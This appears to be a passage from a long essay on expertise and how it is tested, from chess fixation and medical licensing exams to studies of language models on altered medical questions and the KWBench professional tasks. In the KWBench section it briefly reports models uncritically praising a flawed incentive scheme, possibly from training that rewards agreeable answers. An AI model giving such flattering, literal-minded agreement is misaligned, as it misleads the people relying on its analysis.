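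The researchers measured how much the smothered mate hurt strong players' performance by giving weaker players the altered position, which lacked it. With the smothered mate available, strong players did about as well as players three standard deviations below them did without it. That is a gap of some 600 rating points, at which the weaker player almost never wins a game. Other experts did not expect this. Twelve of them, shown both solutions, predicted that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one.

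The players who failed had searched for as long as those who succeeded, usually about ten seconds. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report tracking the eyes of another group of Candidate Masters during such a search. The players said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. A familiar idea directs attention to the facts that support it, so a person can sincerely believe they have considered other possibilities.

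Missing a quicker checkmate doesn't matter in a real game, since both solutions win. But in one position from the second experiment, the familiar move led to a forced loss, and only 13% of Candidate Masters found the right one. Experts still did no worse than weaker players. When Bilalić and colleagues gave the original position to players below Candidate Master level, all of them missed the shorter win. The familiar solution made experts perform far below their own ability, though the best players mostly avoided this effect.

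### When the rules change

Stored procedures are less reliable when the task itself changes. Frensch and Sternberg (1989) had experts and novices play bridge against a computer under altered rules. Experts had more difficulty than novices in adapting to changes in the game's deep structure (Wiley's *Expertise as mental set* mentions a new bidding procedure), while changes that affected only how the game looked troubled novices more.

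Bilalić and colleagues point out that the experts in this experiment still beat the novices at the altered game, although writers on expertise often cite it as proof that experts are rigid. If an expert's score falls from 90 to 70 and a novice's from 50 to 45, the expert has lost four times as much but is still 25 points ahead. They also object that a game with new rules is a new game, in which nobody is yet an expert. That is a fair point about the word "expert", but the result is just as interesting to someone who wants to know how a specialist will cope when the rules change.

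Novices sometimes outperform experts. Wiley cites a 1991 study by Marchant and colleagues in which, after reading about a tax law that disallowed certain standard business deductions, experienced accountants were less likely than novices to apply it correctly. A better-controlled replication reversed another well-known result, Hecht and Proffitt's (1995) finding that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted glass.

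### What experts take with them

If experts relied only on familiar patterns, a specialist working outside their own field would do little better than a beginner. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) describes two experiments that test this. In the earlier one, Voss and colleagues (1983) asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to raise crop production after several poor years. The participants were political scientists specialising in the Soviet Union, political scientists specialising in other regions, chemists, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

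Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was and then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and undergraduates spent little time defining the problem and proposed many concrete measures. Only the Soviet specialists backed their solutions with long chains of argument. The political scientists who specialized in other regions could apply their usual approach to a Soviet policy problem but couldn't defend their answers as well. The chemists' scientific training didn't seem to help them, though Schunn and Anderson note that they may have had the relevant skills but lacked the knowledge to use them here.

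In the later experiment, reported in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, Schraagen (1990) asked participants to design a study of what exactly people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a house brand. Four participants had researched taste and the other senses for at least ten years. Three were psychologists with as much experience of designing experiments, but in other areas. The others were three graduate students and nine undergraduates.

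The psychologists from other areas clarified the question, chose a type of experiment, filled in the details and checked them against general principles of design, in much the same order as the taste researchers. The undergraduates moved between these steps in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from random. One psychologist realised that the problem resembled a study he had done on how people perceive highways, since both involved finding the few dimensions that underlie many judgements. Many undergraduates thought of the Pepsi Challenge, a television commercial about the different question of which cola people prefer.

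When the psychologists didn't know how to continue, they imagined running the experiment. One of them pictured a participant tasting two drinks in a row and realized that the first might affect how the second tasted. He considered a bite of bread, a pause or a neutral drink in between, but admitted he didn't know which would work. Taste researchers rarely needed to imagine the procedure, because they already knew it.

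This missing knowledge affected the psychologists' designs, which other taste researchers rated well below those of the specialists. *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (Schraagen, 1993), the journal article on the study, concludes that the form of the psychologists' reasoning stayed intact while its content suffered. According to Schunn and Anderson, the designs were logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons. The details are uncertain because the group had only three people and Schraagen alone classified their statements. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who marks written plans, because a marker without practical experience of the field may see that a plan is sensible but not that it is unworkable.

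The graduate students had designed only three or four experiments, yet they imagined the procedure about as often as the psychologists with ten years' experience. People may therefore learn an orderly method long before they have the knowledge to make it succeed.

### How new is new?

These experiments differ in what was new about the case, and different kinds of novelty call on different abilities.

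If a boat clicks and won't start but its lights are still bright, the problem looks new to a car mechanic, who only has to recognise the same starter circuit fault that occurs in cars. Beginners find even this hard. *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features* (2020) reports that in most experiments, students who have solved one problem fail on another that has the same deep structure but looks slightly different. Experts do better, according to work by Laura Novick that Schraagen summarises, because they store a problem's deep structure as well as its surface features. A case that looks new may therefore hardly be new to someone with a good representation of the problem.

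Sometimes every part is familiar but the combination is new. A car may have both a weak battery and a failing starter motor, so the lights dim, and the car still won't start after the owner replaces the battery. The solver has to divide up the problem and work out how the parts affect one another. Bilalić and colleagues tested this in their third chess experiment, with 12 specialists in one opening. The players first saw a position where a standard plan works, then one where a misplaced bishop spoils it. They got both right. In the final position the bishop was still in the wrong place, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan work again. Four of the five Grandmasters found it and none of the seven other players did. Most of them had thought of the plan and dismissed it.

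A changed constraint removes something the usual procedure depends on. A mechanic without a voltmeter can't take the normal measurement, but one who knows its purpose may use a spare bulb to see whether current reaches the motor. Adapting this way requires knowing the reason for each step and being able to stop doing what has always worked. The bridge players and the accountants had trouble with this kind of change.

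The hardest cases are those with an unknown cause, where nothing the solver remembers explains what is happening. The solver has to notice that the facts don't fit, think of possible explanations and find an observation that would tell them apart. Klein's lieutenant only noticed that the facts didn't fit, but that was enough to save his crew. Two of the taste researchers in Schraagen's study also proposed explanations. They asked whether the complaints about Coca-Cola had anything to do with taste, and suggested detergent left in the bottles, a change in raw materials, the price, and a generation of cola drinkers growing older.

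Experimental evidence is thinnest on how experts work out a cause that nobody has given them. Schunn and Anderson came fairly close to testing this when they asked psychologists and undergraduates to find out why spacing out study sessions improves memory. Participants designed experiments on a computer, which returned results. Even psychologists who had done little or no research on memory used many general research skills that the undergraduates lacked. But Schunn and Anderson had supplied two competing theories, so nobody had to think of an explanation from scratch.

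How new a case is also depends on who is solving it. The cola problem was close to routine for taste researchers but unfamiliar to other psychologists, so a tester can't call a question novel without some idea of what the solver has seen before. Rewording textbook problems shows whether the solver can recognize a familiar problem in new wording, but not what happens when a constraint changes.

### Is it only a larger store of patterns?

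Bilalić and colleagues doubt that flexibility is a separate ability. They think better players are more flexible because they have more and finer patterns (called chunks and templates in theories of chess skill), including patterns for rare situations. They therefore think rigid experts would become more flexible by gaining more expertise.

The second chess experiment supports this view well. In four difficult positions, each with a tempting but inferior move, International Masters and Grandmasters saw the best move immediately half the time, and Candidate Masters 9% of the time. A player who recognises the best move at once has no fixation to overcome. The strongest players also did better when they had to search. In the three positions where at least one player saw the best move at once, the strongest players later found it in 11 of the 12 cases where they had first missed it, compared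 with 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters. Bilalić and colleagues attribute this to knowledge too, because knowledge determines which moves a player considers and how accurately they judge the results.

Schraagen draws the opposite conclusion from the cola study, that experts have a flexibility beyond knowledge of their field. His psychologists had no stored patterns for tasting drinks. A defender of the pattern view could reasonably reply that "present the drinks in random order" is also a stored pattern, only a more general one. But this stretches the word, because imagining an experiment and discovering a flaw in it is more than recognizing a familiar situation with a response attached. No result could count against the theory if "pattern" meant anything a person has ever learned. The same ambiguity about what counts as a pattern affects arguments about AI models that solve problems nobody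 had solved before.

To find out whether adaptive expertise is more than a larger store of patterns, researchers would have to compare people with equal stores. They could match specialists on experience and on their speed and accuracy with ordinary cases, then test separately whether each one can tell which variations of a procedure would still work. They would then change a constraint so that the familiar response fails. If adaptive expertise is only a larger store, the specialists should all struggle about equally. If understanding adds something, those who judged the variations well should recover sooner. Bilalić and colleagues came closest to such a match by studying chess players who specialised in the same opening, but the players who solved the last position had a median rating almost 300 points above the rest, so they presumably knew more patterns too.

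A training experiment would be stronger evidence. Researchers could randomly assign beginners to uniform or varied practice, continue until both groups do equally well on ordinary cases, and then change a constraint. Varied practice also gives people more varied patterns to recall, so the final test would have to differ from everything either group had practised. The result would still apply only to skills that people can learn in weeks or months. Hatano and Inagaki point out that becoming a top abacus expert takes thousands of hours. Researchers can't randomly assign people to that much practice.

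## How do professions test whether a person can perform?

Licensing bodies decide who may treat patients or fly aircraft. They can't watch every candidate work for years first, so they need a test that takes hours or days and still predicts how well someone will do the job. Medicine is the best profession to study here because medical schools have tried most of the possible test formats, and researchers have compared some of the scores with later patient outcomes.

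### Miller's four levels

Many of these tests follow a scheme from Miller (1990), *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, which divides competence into four levels that textbooks usually draw as a pyramid. At the lowest level, a doctor "knows" the facts. At the second, she "knows how" to use them, such as to reach a diagnosis from a written case. At the third, she "shows how" by examining a patient, or an actor playing one, in front of an examiner. The top level is what she "does" in her own practice. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, stresses that assessments of the lower three levels take place in artificial situations.

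Recall belongs to the bottom level, and operational skill is closest to the top one. *Entrustment Decision Making* proposes a fifth level above it, "trusted", for people whose supervisors believe they have enough experience to act sensibly when something unexpected happens. This level is close to adaptive expertise, and supervisors must judge how the person would handle cases that nobody has yet seen them handle.

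Canada's licensing examination of the 1990s covered the first three levels. According to *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007), candidates answered about 450 multiple-choice questions and made decisions in 36 to 40 short written cases, then went through 20 staged encounters after at least a year of further training.

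### Why one case is not enough

The reason for using twenty encounters goes back to the 1970s, when Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka of Michigan State University set out to find the general skill behind good diagnosis. They asked students and experienced doctors to think aloud while examining actors who played patients. According to *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005), everyone worked in much the same way. They thought of several possible diagnoses within minutes, then looked for evidence for and against each, but the better diagnosticians started with better ideas.

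Elstein and colleagues (1978) also found that success on one case was a poor predictor of success on the next. The correlation between two cases was typically between 0.1 and 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Researchers call this case specificity or content specificity. *The assessment of professional competence* (van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2010) reports that it was later found in practically every method of assessment.

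A standard formula gives the number of cases a test needs. If any two cases correlate at r, a test with k cases has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely people's scores would agree with their scores on another set of similar cases. With r = 0.2, a single case has a reliability of 0.2, five cases reach 0.56, and 16 cases reach 0.8, a common target for important examinations. With r = 0.1, reaching 0.8 takes 36 cases.

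This counted against the most popular test of clinical reasoning at the time, the patient management problem. It was the most realistic written test available, a long simulation in which the candidate chose what to ask, examine and prescribe. A single one could take 90 minutes, so 16 would have taken 24 hours. *A practical guide to assessing clinical decision-making skills using the key features* (Farmer and Page, 2005) lists other faults. The scoring often rewarded thoroughness, and experienced doctors did not score higher than junior ones, although they were expected to. The results also correlated so highly with ordinary knowledge tests that they added little.

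Later work has qualified the idea of case specificity. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, analysed three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating students, with about 35 written cases in each. If skill were specific to each case, a student who did well on one question about a patient should have done well on the others about that patient. But about 80% of the error came from differences between questions within a case. Kreiter and Bergus, in *Case Specificity*, ask whether the phenomenon is partly an artefact of imprecise measurement. The theory that diagnostic skill is separate for each disease is now much less secure, though the practical advice changes only slightly, to asking two or three questions on each of many cases.

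### Key-feature problems

Georges Bordage and Gordon Page developed the key-feature problem to replace the long simulations. Question writers think of real patients they have seen and agree on the few decisions that determined how each case went, especially those that candidates tend to get wrong. They ask only about those decisions, which leaves time for many more cases.

In an example from Farmer and Page, a 35-year-old woman sees a doctor after a day of severe watery diarrhoea. The case description gives her pulse, which is fast, and her blood pressure, which drops when she stands up. Her mouth is dry. She works as a cook in a care home. The first question asks which clinical problems the doctor would focus on immediately and allows up to three answers. A candidate gets one mark for writing "dehydration" or a synonym such as "fluid loss", and nothing for anything else. Anyone who lists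 more than three problems also gets nothing, which discourages candidates from writing down everything that comes to mind. A later question asks what else to do once she is stable. Notifying the public health authority earns a mark because she prepares food in a care home.

The candidate has to notice the signs of dehydration among the other details and decide that they come first, rather than answer a question about what the signs are. This seems to bring the format closer to practical work. In *Design and implementation of virtual patients for learning of clinical reasoning*, students' scores on key-feature problems correlated at 0.54 with their scores on a practical examination, compared with 0.41 for multiple-choice questions that also described a patient.

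The main weakness, as in the question about the car that won't start, is that the question writer has already found the details that matter. A doctor who would never have asked about the woman's job or measured her blood pressure twice can still get full marks.

### Script concordance tests

A key-feature problem needs a right answer, but doctors often have to act when experienced colleagues would disagree. Script concordance tests, named after doctors' illness scripts, are for these situations. Each question asks how one new fact changes the doctor's opinion.

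*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) includes an item about an elderly patient who may have a blood clot in the lung. The doctor is considering a scan that would help show whether there is a clot, then learns that the patient's kidneys have not always worked perfectly. The dye used in the scan can damage kidneys. The candidate rates how this affects the case for the scan, from −2 (strongly contraindicated) to +2 (strongly indicated).

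A panel of experienced doctors sets the scoring key by taking the test. The mark for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose 15 members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. A candidate gets 15/15 = 1 mark for −2, 2/15 = 0.13 for −1, 1/15 = 0.07 for 0 and nothing for the positive answers. A test with 20 cases and 60 questions takes about an hour and reaches a reliability above 0.75.

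One objection to this format is that the score measures agreement with a panel of experts. *Pain Management in Older Adults* used a panel of 13 geriatricians and acknowledges that its scores reflect their pooled opinion, not an external standard. If most of the panel shares a bad habit, a candidate who answers correctly loses marks. Fournier and colleagues concede that researchers still debate how best to score the format. Researchers have since given such tests to AI models.

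### Staged practical examinations

In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move through a series of stations and perform a set task at each. *Examiner effect on the objective structured clinical exam* describes a station used at five German medical schools, where students had up to five minutes to examine an actor's knee or shoulder and explain what they were doing. A checklist of examination steps counted for two-thirds of the mark, and five general ratings of how the student dealt with the patient counted for the rest.

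When van der Vleuten and colleagues introduced OSCEs at their own school, students immediately began to memorise the checklists that were supposed to make the examination objective, and the performance became trivial. A student who performs memorised steps in the right order has reached "shows how" on Miller's pyramid by recall. According to *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, checklists also often fail to show whether a poor performance came from a gap in knowledge, skill or reasoning.

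Van der Vleuten and colleagues report that two examiners agree slightly less when they give overall ratings than when they fill in checklists, but that overall ratings are more consistent from one exam station to the next and better at distinguishing levels of expertise. Overall ratings only help if the examiners can recognise good work.

### Who counts as an expert?

Script concordance panels and OSCE ratings both depend on experts, whom the people running the test must choose. In 1991 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Jacqui Smith proposed choosing experts by performance instead of reputation. The researcher first looks for tasks that capture the essence of the work and that anyone can attempt under the same conditions. De Groot's task of choosing a move in a chess position qualifies, since good moves win games. The researcher then compares how stronger and weaker people do the task,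 for instance by having them think aloud, and finally studies how the best ones acquired their methods.

A medical version might use X-rays of patients whose diagnosis a biopsy later confirmed. Any radiologist could read the same images, and the researcher would know who was right. The method only works for cases with known answers. Collections of ordinary cases will also contain few novel ones, so a routine expert may look as good as an adaptive one.

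Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson, writing in the same book, showed why reputation is a poor substitute. They reviewed studies in which doctors, psychologists and other professionals made predictions from a set of facts about each case. The professionals often did no better than a simple rule that gave each fact a fixed weight and added them up, and sometimes little better than novices. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, for example, pathologists looked at tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, and rated the tissue's features and the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived. A statistical formula that combined the pathologists' own ratings of the features did predict survival to some extent, which showed that they had recognized relevant features but combined them badly.

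This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, because pathologists seldom learn how long their patients survived. People can still beat a formula when they know a rare fact that overrides everything else. For example, a formula may predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning can predict that he won't.

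Often nobody knows the right answer, even afterwards. David Weiss and James Shanteau (2003) proposed a measure of expertise for these situations. They argued that an expert must tell different cases apart (discrimination) and judge the same case the same way twice (consistency). Their index divides discrimination by inconsistency. For example, two doctors might rate how urgently three patients need treatment, on a scale from 1 to 10, and later rate them again without realising they are the same patients.

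| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 1, then 2 | 3, then 7 |
| Patient 2 | 5, then 6 | 4, then 8 |
| Patient 3 | 9, then 10 | 5, then 9 |

Doctor A's average ratings for the three patients are 1.5, 5.5 and 9.5, which have a variance of 16. Her two ratings of any one patient have a variance of 0.5, so her ratio is 16 / 0.5 = 32. Doctor B's ratings vary more when he rates the same patient again than they do between patients. His averages are 5, 6 and 7, with a variance of 1, while his repeated ratings have a variance of 8, so his ratio is 1 / 8 = 0.125.

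The index can show that someone lacks expertise, but it can't prove that anyone has it. Weiss and Shanteau accepted that a person can earn a high ratio by carefully applying a wrong rule. A doctor who rated urgency by the patient's height, for example, would be perfectly consistent and would distinguish tall patients from short ones very well. A computer program that always returns the same output for the same input has no inconsistency, even if its judgements are wrong.

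### Do knowledge scores predict results?

Despite these problems, scores on a plain knowledge examination predict how doctors perform later, so its defenders can still argue for using it to choose doctors.

Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors who took the Canadian practical examination between 1993 and 1996 and went on to work in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, regulators had upheld 696 complaints against them. The researchers calculated how much the complaint rate changed when a doctor's score was two standard deviations lower, roughly the difference between an average candidate and one near the bottom.

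| Part of the examination | Change in complaints with a lower score |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 25% more |
| Key-feature problems | 51% more |
| Practical: communication | 38% more |
| Practical: history and examination | no clear change |
| Practical: problem solving | no clear change |

The multiple-choice questions did predict complaints, although the key-feature problems seem to have predicted them better. The difference is uncertain because the margins of error overlap (3% to 50% for the multiple-choice questions and 25% to 84% for the key-feature problems). But the key-feature score was also much less reliable, which normally makes a score a worse predictor. Reliability doesn't explain the practical examination's failure either, since the part on history and examination was about as reliable as the key-feature problems. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the key-feature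 problems did well because their writers deliberately chose decisions where doctors' mistakes harm patients.

Complaints are a crude measure of a doctor's work, and other measures gave less consistent results. In *The Quebec-Ontario Follow-up Study* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2009), higher key-feature scores were linked to fewer emergency visits by patients with badly controlled asthma, and no other score was linked to these visits. But when colleagues inspected 208 of the doctors, the multiple-choice score predicted who would fail and the key-feature score did not. Only 15 failed, so this result is uncertain. Male doctors with higher overall scores were more likely to prescribe antibiotics for viral infections, which antibiotics don't treat.

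Larger studies have compared doctors' examination scores with patient deaths. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014), by Norcini and colleagues, covers 60,958 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania, under doctors who had trained abroad. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score on a written licensing examination was associated with a 4% lower risk of patients dying in hospital. A later study of 196,881 stays, *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (2024), found about 5.5% lower odds of death.

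Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, compared how well doctors' written examination scores and their supervisors' ratings predicted patient deaths. The supervisors had watched the doctors work for years and rated them at the end of their hospital training. The study covered 6,898 doctors and compared those within the same hospital, so the result can't simply reflect better doctors working in better hospitals. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of the examination were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all patients died in that time, so the difference is roughly three deaths per thousand patients. The supervisors' ratings did not predict these deaths.

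There is a strong case for written examinations. A test higher on Miller's pyramid isn't automatically a better predictor, and a short written paper can be a better predictor than the opinion of people who have seen the candidate work.

It is less clear that recall explains the link between scores and patient deaths. Van der Vleuten and colleagues note that written certifying examinations in the United States and Canada had moved from testing what doctors know to using short scenarios to test whether they know how to apply it. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM, 2025), which owns a test that lets doctors look things up, reported that patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were again 8% less likely to die within seven days. Being able to look up a fact should narrow the gap between doctors who remember it and doctors who don't, yet higher scores still went with fewer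 deaths.

### Why knowledge predicts performance in people

Factual knowledge can directly help a person perform. Norman describes an experiment in which people learned to diagnose diseases either by memorising lists of features or with an explanation of the mechanism. A week later, the memorisers had become less accurate, but those given the explanation had not. In another experiment, with very difficult kidney cases, specialists drew on far more basic science than novices did and were much more successful.

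But Norman also warns that knowledge and success may be correlated because both depend on something else. Experience could plausibly explain the link, since doctors learn facts while they treat patients. A doctor who knows an unusual side effect of a drug has quite possibly seen it. General ability and diligence could also explain it, because a careful person is likely to study hard and to check on a patient twice.

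An examination can predict how many of a doctor's patients recover even if knowing the facts it tests makes no difference to recovery. Suppose that 90% of patients recover under a well-practised doctor and 80% under an unpractised one, whatever facts the doctor knows. Suppose also that 80% of high scorers are well practised, but only 20% of low scorers. Then 88% of the high scorers' patients recover (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80), compared with 82% of the low scorers' patients. Someone who had memorised the textbook but never treated anyone would get a top score, but only 80% of his patients would recover, fewer than under the average low scorer.

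Time on the job can't be the whole explanation, because the examination still predicted deaths after Gray and colleagues accounted for years of experience. But doctors may learn very different amounts in the same number of years, and no one has separated that from the direct effect of knowing more.

All the doctors in these studies also had clinical training, so the results show that, among people who have practised, those who score higher tend to do better. The studies include no one who had the knowledge without the practice, because licensing bodies don't let such people treat patients.

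A language model trained on text is much more like the man who memorised the textbook. It can learn the facts about a side effect from a thousand documents without ever having given the drug or seen a patient react. A high score is therefore not a sign that the model has the experience that usually comes with such a score in people. It points only to the direct benefit of knowing the facts, and nobody has measured how large that benefit is on its own.

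The comparison with people is imperfect and may understate what models can do. Their training text includes case reports, accounts of failed repairs and worked solutions, and reading millions of these might replace some of what people learn by doing. Developers also train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which is a form of practice with feedback. This is easiest to arrange in fields such as programming, where a computer can check the result at once, and harder where someone has to wait for a patient to recover or an experiment to finish. Knowledge may therefore predict a model's performance fairly well in one field and poorly in another, and an evaluator can't learn which fields are which from studies of doctors.

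## Do AI models that know the facts also solve the problem?

Language models now do very well on professional examinations. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 (GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each correctly answered between 95% and 98% of 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. A model with that score knows the facts but may still misjudge what kind of problem a patient has. Researchers have looked for this weakness by giving models tests that psychologists and medical schools devised for people, by altering familiar questions, and by setting problems whose answers nobody had published. The results are mixed, and they come from models up to two years apart, a long time in this field, so the date of each result matters.

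### Sorting physics problems

In August 2025, Gerd Kortemeyer, a physicist who had helped to show how hard the card-sorting experiment is to replicate, tried a version of it on OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking (Kortemeyer, 2025, *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*). He could not get the original cards, so he uploaded 60 questions from two of his own final exams and asked the model to sort them by how similar their solutions were. Its categories included "Momentum & collisions" and "Rotation & torque", and none was about cars or ramps. It also set aside one question that contained no physics. Kortemeyer concludes that the result was not novice-like.

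This is weak evidence about how the model represents problems. The categories resemble the chapter titles of an introductory textbook, and a model could choose many of them from vocabulary alone, for example by putting any question with a capacitor under circuits. The 1981 researchers guarded against this in their second study by varying objects and principles separately, but ordinary exam questions aren't designed that way. Kortemeyer also ran the sort only once, with all the questions in a single batch, and no students or professors sorted the same questions for comparison.

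His other results are more informative. GPT-5 Thinking solved 27 of 30 questions on one exam and 25 of 30 on the other, and most of its errors involved circuit diagrams or drawings that students make with a ruler. He also gave it a problem that students often get wrong. A 60-kilogram woman stands on a scale in an elevator. The elevator and scale together have a mass of 815 kilograms, and the cable pulls upward with a force of 9,410 newtons. The model had to find what the scale reads, what it would read on the Moon with the same pull, and what it would read on Earth for a toddler with a fifth of the woman's mass.

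Many students put in the numbers at once. The model worked with symbols and found that the reading is

N = mT / M

where m is the person's mass, T is the pull of the cable and M is the total mass of elevator, scale and person. Gravity has dropped out, so the scale reads 645 newtons on the Moon as well as on Earth. The toddler's reading is 137 newtons and not a fifth of 645, which would be 129, because the total mass changes too. When Kortemeyer asked the model to act like an undergraduate, its tone became more casual but its method hardly changed. He had published an article about this very problem in 2016, though, so the model may have seen a solution.

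### Problems that arrive without a label

Kortemeyer told the model to look for similar solutions, but at work nobody says what kind of problem has come up. In April 2026, Ankit Maloo of the company Clio AI published *KWBench*, which tested whether models work this out for themselves on 223 professional tasks where the obvious reading leads to the wrong analysis.

In one task, a company rewards its developers for finding bugs, and the number of bugs found has risen by 316%. The data also show that in 67% of cases, the developer who found the bug had written the code. Every model praised the scheme's success, and none noticed that it pays developers to put bugs in and then find them.

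Maloo removed comments from the background files that gave away the answer, and rewrote details that stood out too much. He gave every model a tool for running calculations, so that arithmetic mistakes wouldn't look like failures of recognition. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked each answer against 15 yes-or-no criteria. Five are mandatory and mostly test whether the answer addresses the right problem. An answer that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise its score is

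0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where g and i are the shares it meets of two sets of five further criteria, for thoroughness and for excellence.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 16 models, passing the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 came second with 21.1%. When Claude Opus 4.6 passed, it averaged 83%. Even on the tasks where it scored zero, it met about 60% of the criteria for thoroughness. A reader who judged those answers by their polish would probably have accepted many of them.

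The pass rate may make models look less capable than they are, because a model must meet all five criteria to pass a task. A model that met each one 77.5% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 28% of the tasks (0.775⁵). Some criteria are also specific. One task asks for a performance plan for a difficult engineer who once sued an employer, and he must be able to reach every goal in the plan without his colleagues' cooperation. A good employment lawyer might miss one of the five requirements or disagree with it. KWBench has no expert baseline, so we don't know how often that would happen.

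The differences between types of task are better evidence that recognition is the obstacle. The pass rates for ordinary professional work, such as financial analysis and research planning, ranged from 50% to 75%. For tasks that turn on other people's hidden motives, they ranged from 0% to 39%. (These figures are apparently the shares of tasks that at least one of the top eight models passed, since those models averaged only 17.8% each.)

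Maloo writes that the same models can explain the relevant concepts when asked, but fail to apply them unprompted. That would make them like the physics novice who knew it mattered whether the block was at rest but didn't know what to do about it. But Maloo has not rerun the tasks with a hint about the kind of problem, which he acknowledges would be the direct test. His results therefore don't rule out that a model couldn't solve the problem even with the right framing, or that it recognised the problem but kept to the literal request. Maloo half suggests the second explanation when he blames training that rewards agreeable answers.

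The hint matters for tests of dangerous capabilities because a knowledgeable user can supply it. A model that fails only when nobody frames the problem may still be very useful to an expert who can frame it, but much less useful to a novice.

One author at one company created KWBench and made the final choice of criteria from drafts by several AI models, though practitioners reviewed the tasks for realism. The scores are also limited to models from early 2026 or before, but a somewhat similar test suggests that newer models still struggle. AA-Briefcase, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, sets projects whose facts are scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages and transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks. That is again a strict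 standard, but on 31 of the 91 tasks no model met even half of the criteria.

### Familiar medical questions, changed

Researchers can change an exam question that models answer correctly and see whether the models still get it right. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with 68 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. All six models they tested did worse. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were trained to reason before answering, lost the least, falling from 93% to 84% and from 96% to 79% respectively. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%.

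Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that reasons should do equally well. But the task has changed a little. A candidate could choose "Reassurance", the right answer to one original question, because it seemed the best of the four. In the altered version, she must be confident that each of the remaining treatments is wrong. That is probably harder for people too, but no doctors took the altered test.

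*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, November 2026), a larger study, removed the answer options altogether. Across 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna from July 2026, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two largest drops were in models that Google had specialised for medicine. Part of the loss may again come from the questions. Without options, a question about the most appropriate next step can have several defensible answers, but the answer key contains only one.

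Nananukul and Kejriwal also checked for memorised questions by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four, which suggests that they had seen some of the questions before. But their accuracy did not fall on the questions they could not reconstruct, as it should have if their scores had depended on memorisation. The check isn't conclusive, because a model may have seen a question and still be unable to reproduce it.

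Newly written questions give a similar result. In February 2026, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik gave five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) 50 questions from a published book and 50 they had written themselves (*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, 2026). The models got 97.7% right overall and scored only 1.4 percentage points lower on the new questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an earlier study they cite, GPT-3.5 scored 68.2% on genetics questions and did better on questions that called for memory than on those that called for critical thinking.

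The 2026 models had therefore not simply memorized the answers. But although the new questions were unpublished, they imitated those of a specialist examination, so they did not present novel cases. They were also too easy to reveal much, since every model answered 88 of the 100 questions correctly in both English and Turkish. The errors clustered in multi-step probability calculations and in facts that had recently changed. Whenever a question led to two or more errors, every model that erred chose the same wrong option, so asking a second model would have given little protection against mistakes.

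*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing novel cases. Its 100 questions each contain a familiar pattern that suggests the wrong answer, much as the smothered mate hid a quicker win from strong chess players. One question describes a patient on blood thinners who was born without a brain, and includes an answer option involving bleeding in the brain. Another is about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, for which OpenAI's o1 suggested a special forehead cuff that doesn't exist. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, while five physicians averaged 66%.

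These models date from around the end of 2024. Kim and colleagues designed the questions to exploit a weakness they suspected in models, and a test designed around physicians' weaknesses might have reversed the ranking. DeepSeek-R1 reliably answered nine of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong.

Models trained further on medical material show most clearly that examination scores can rise without an improvement in skill. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several of these models did much better on examination questions than the general models they came from, but worse on a test based on clinical records. Larger general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 60% on that test.

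### How much should a new fact matter?

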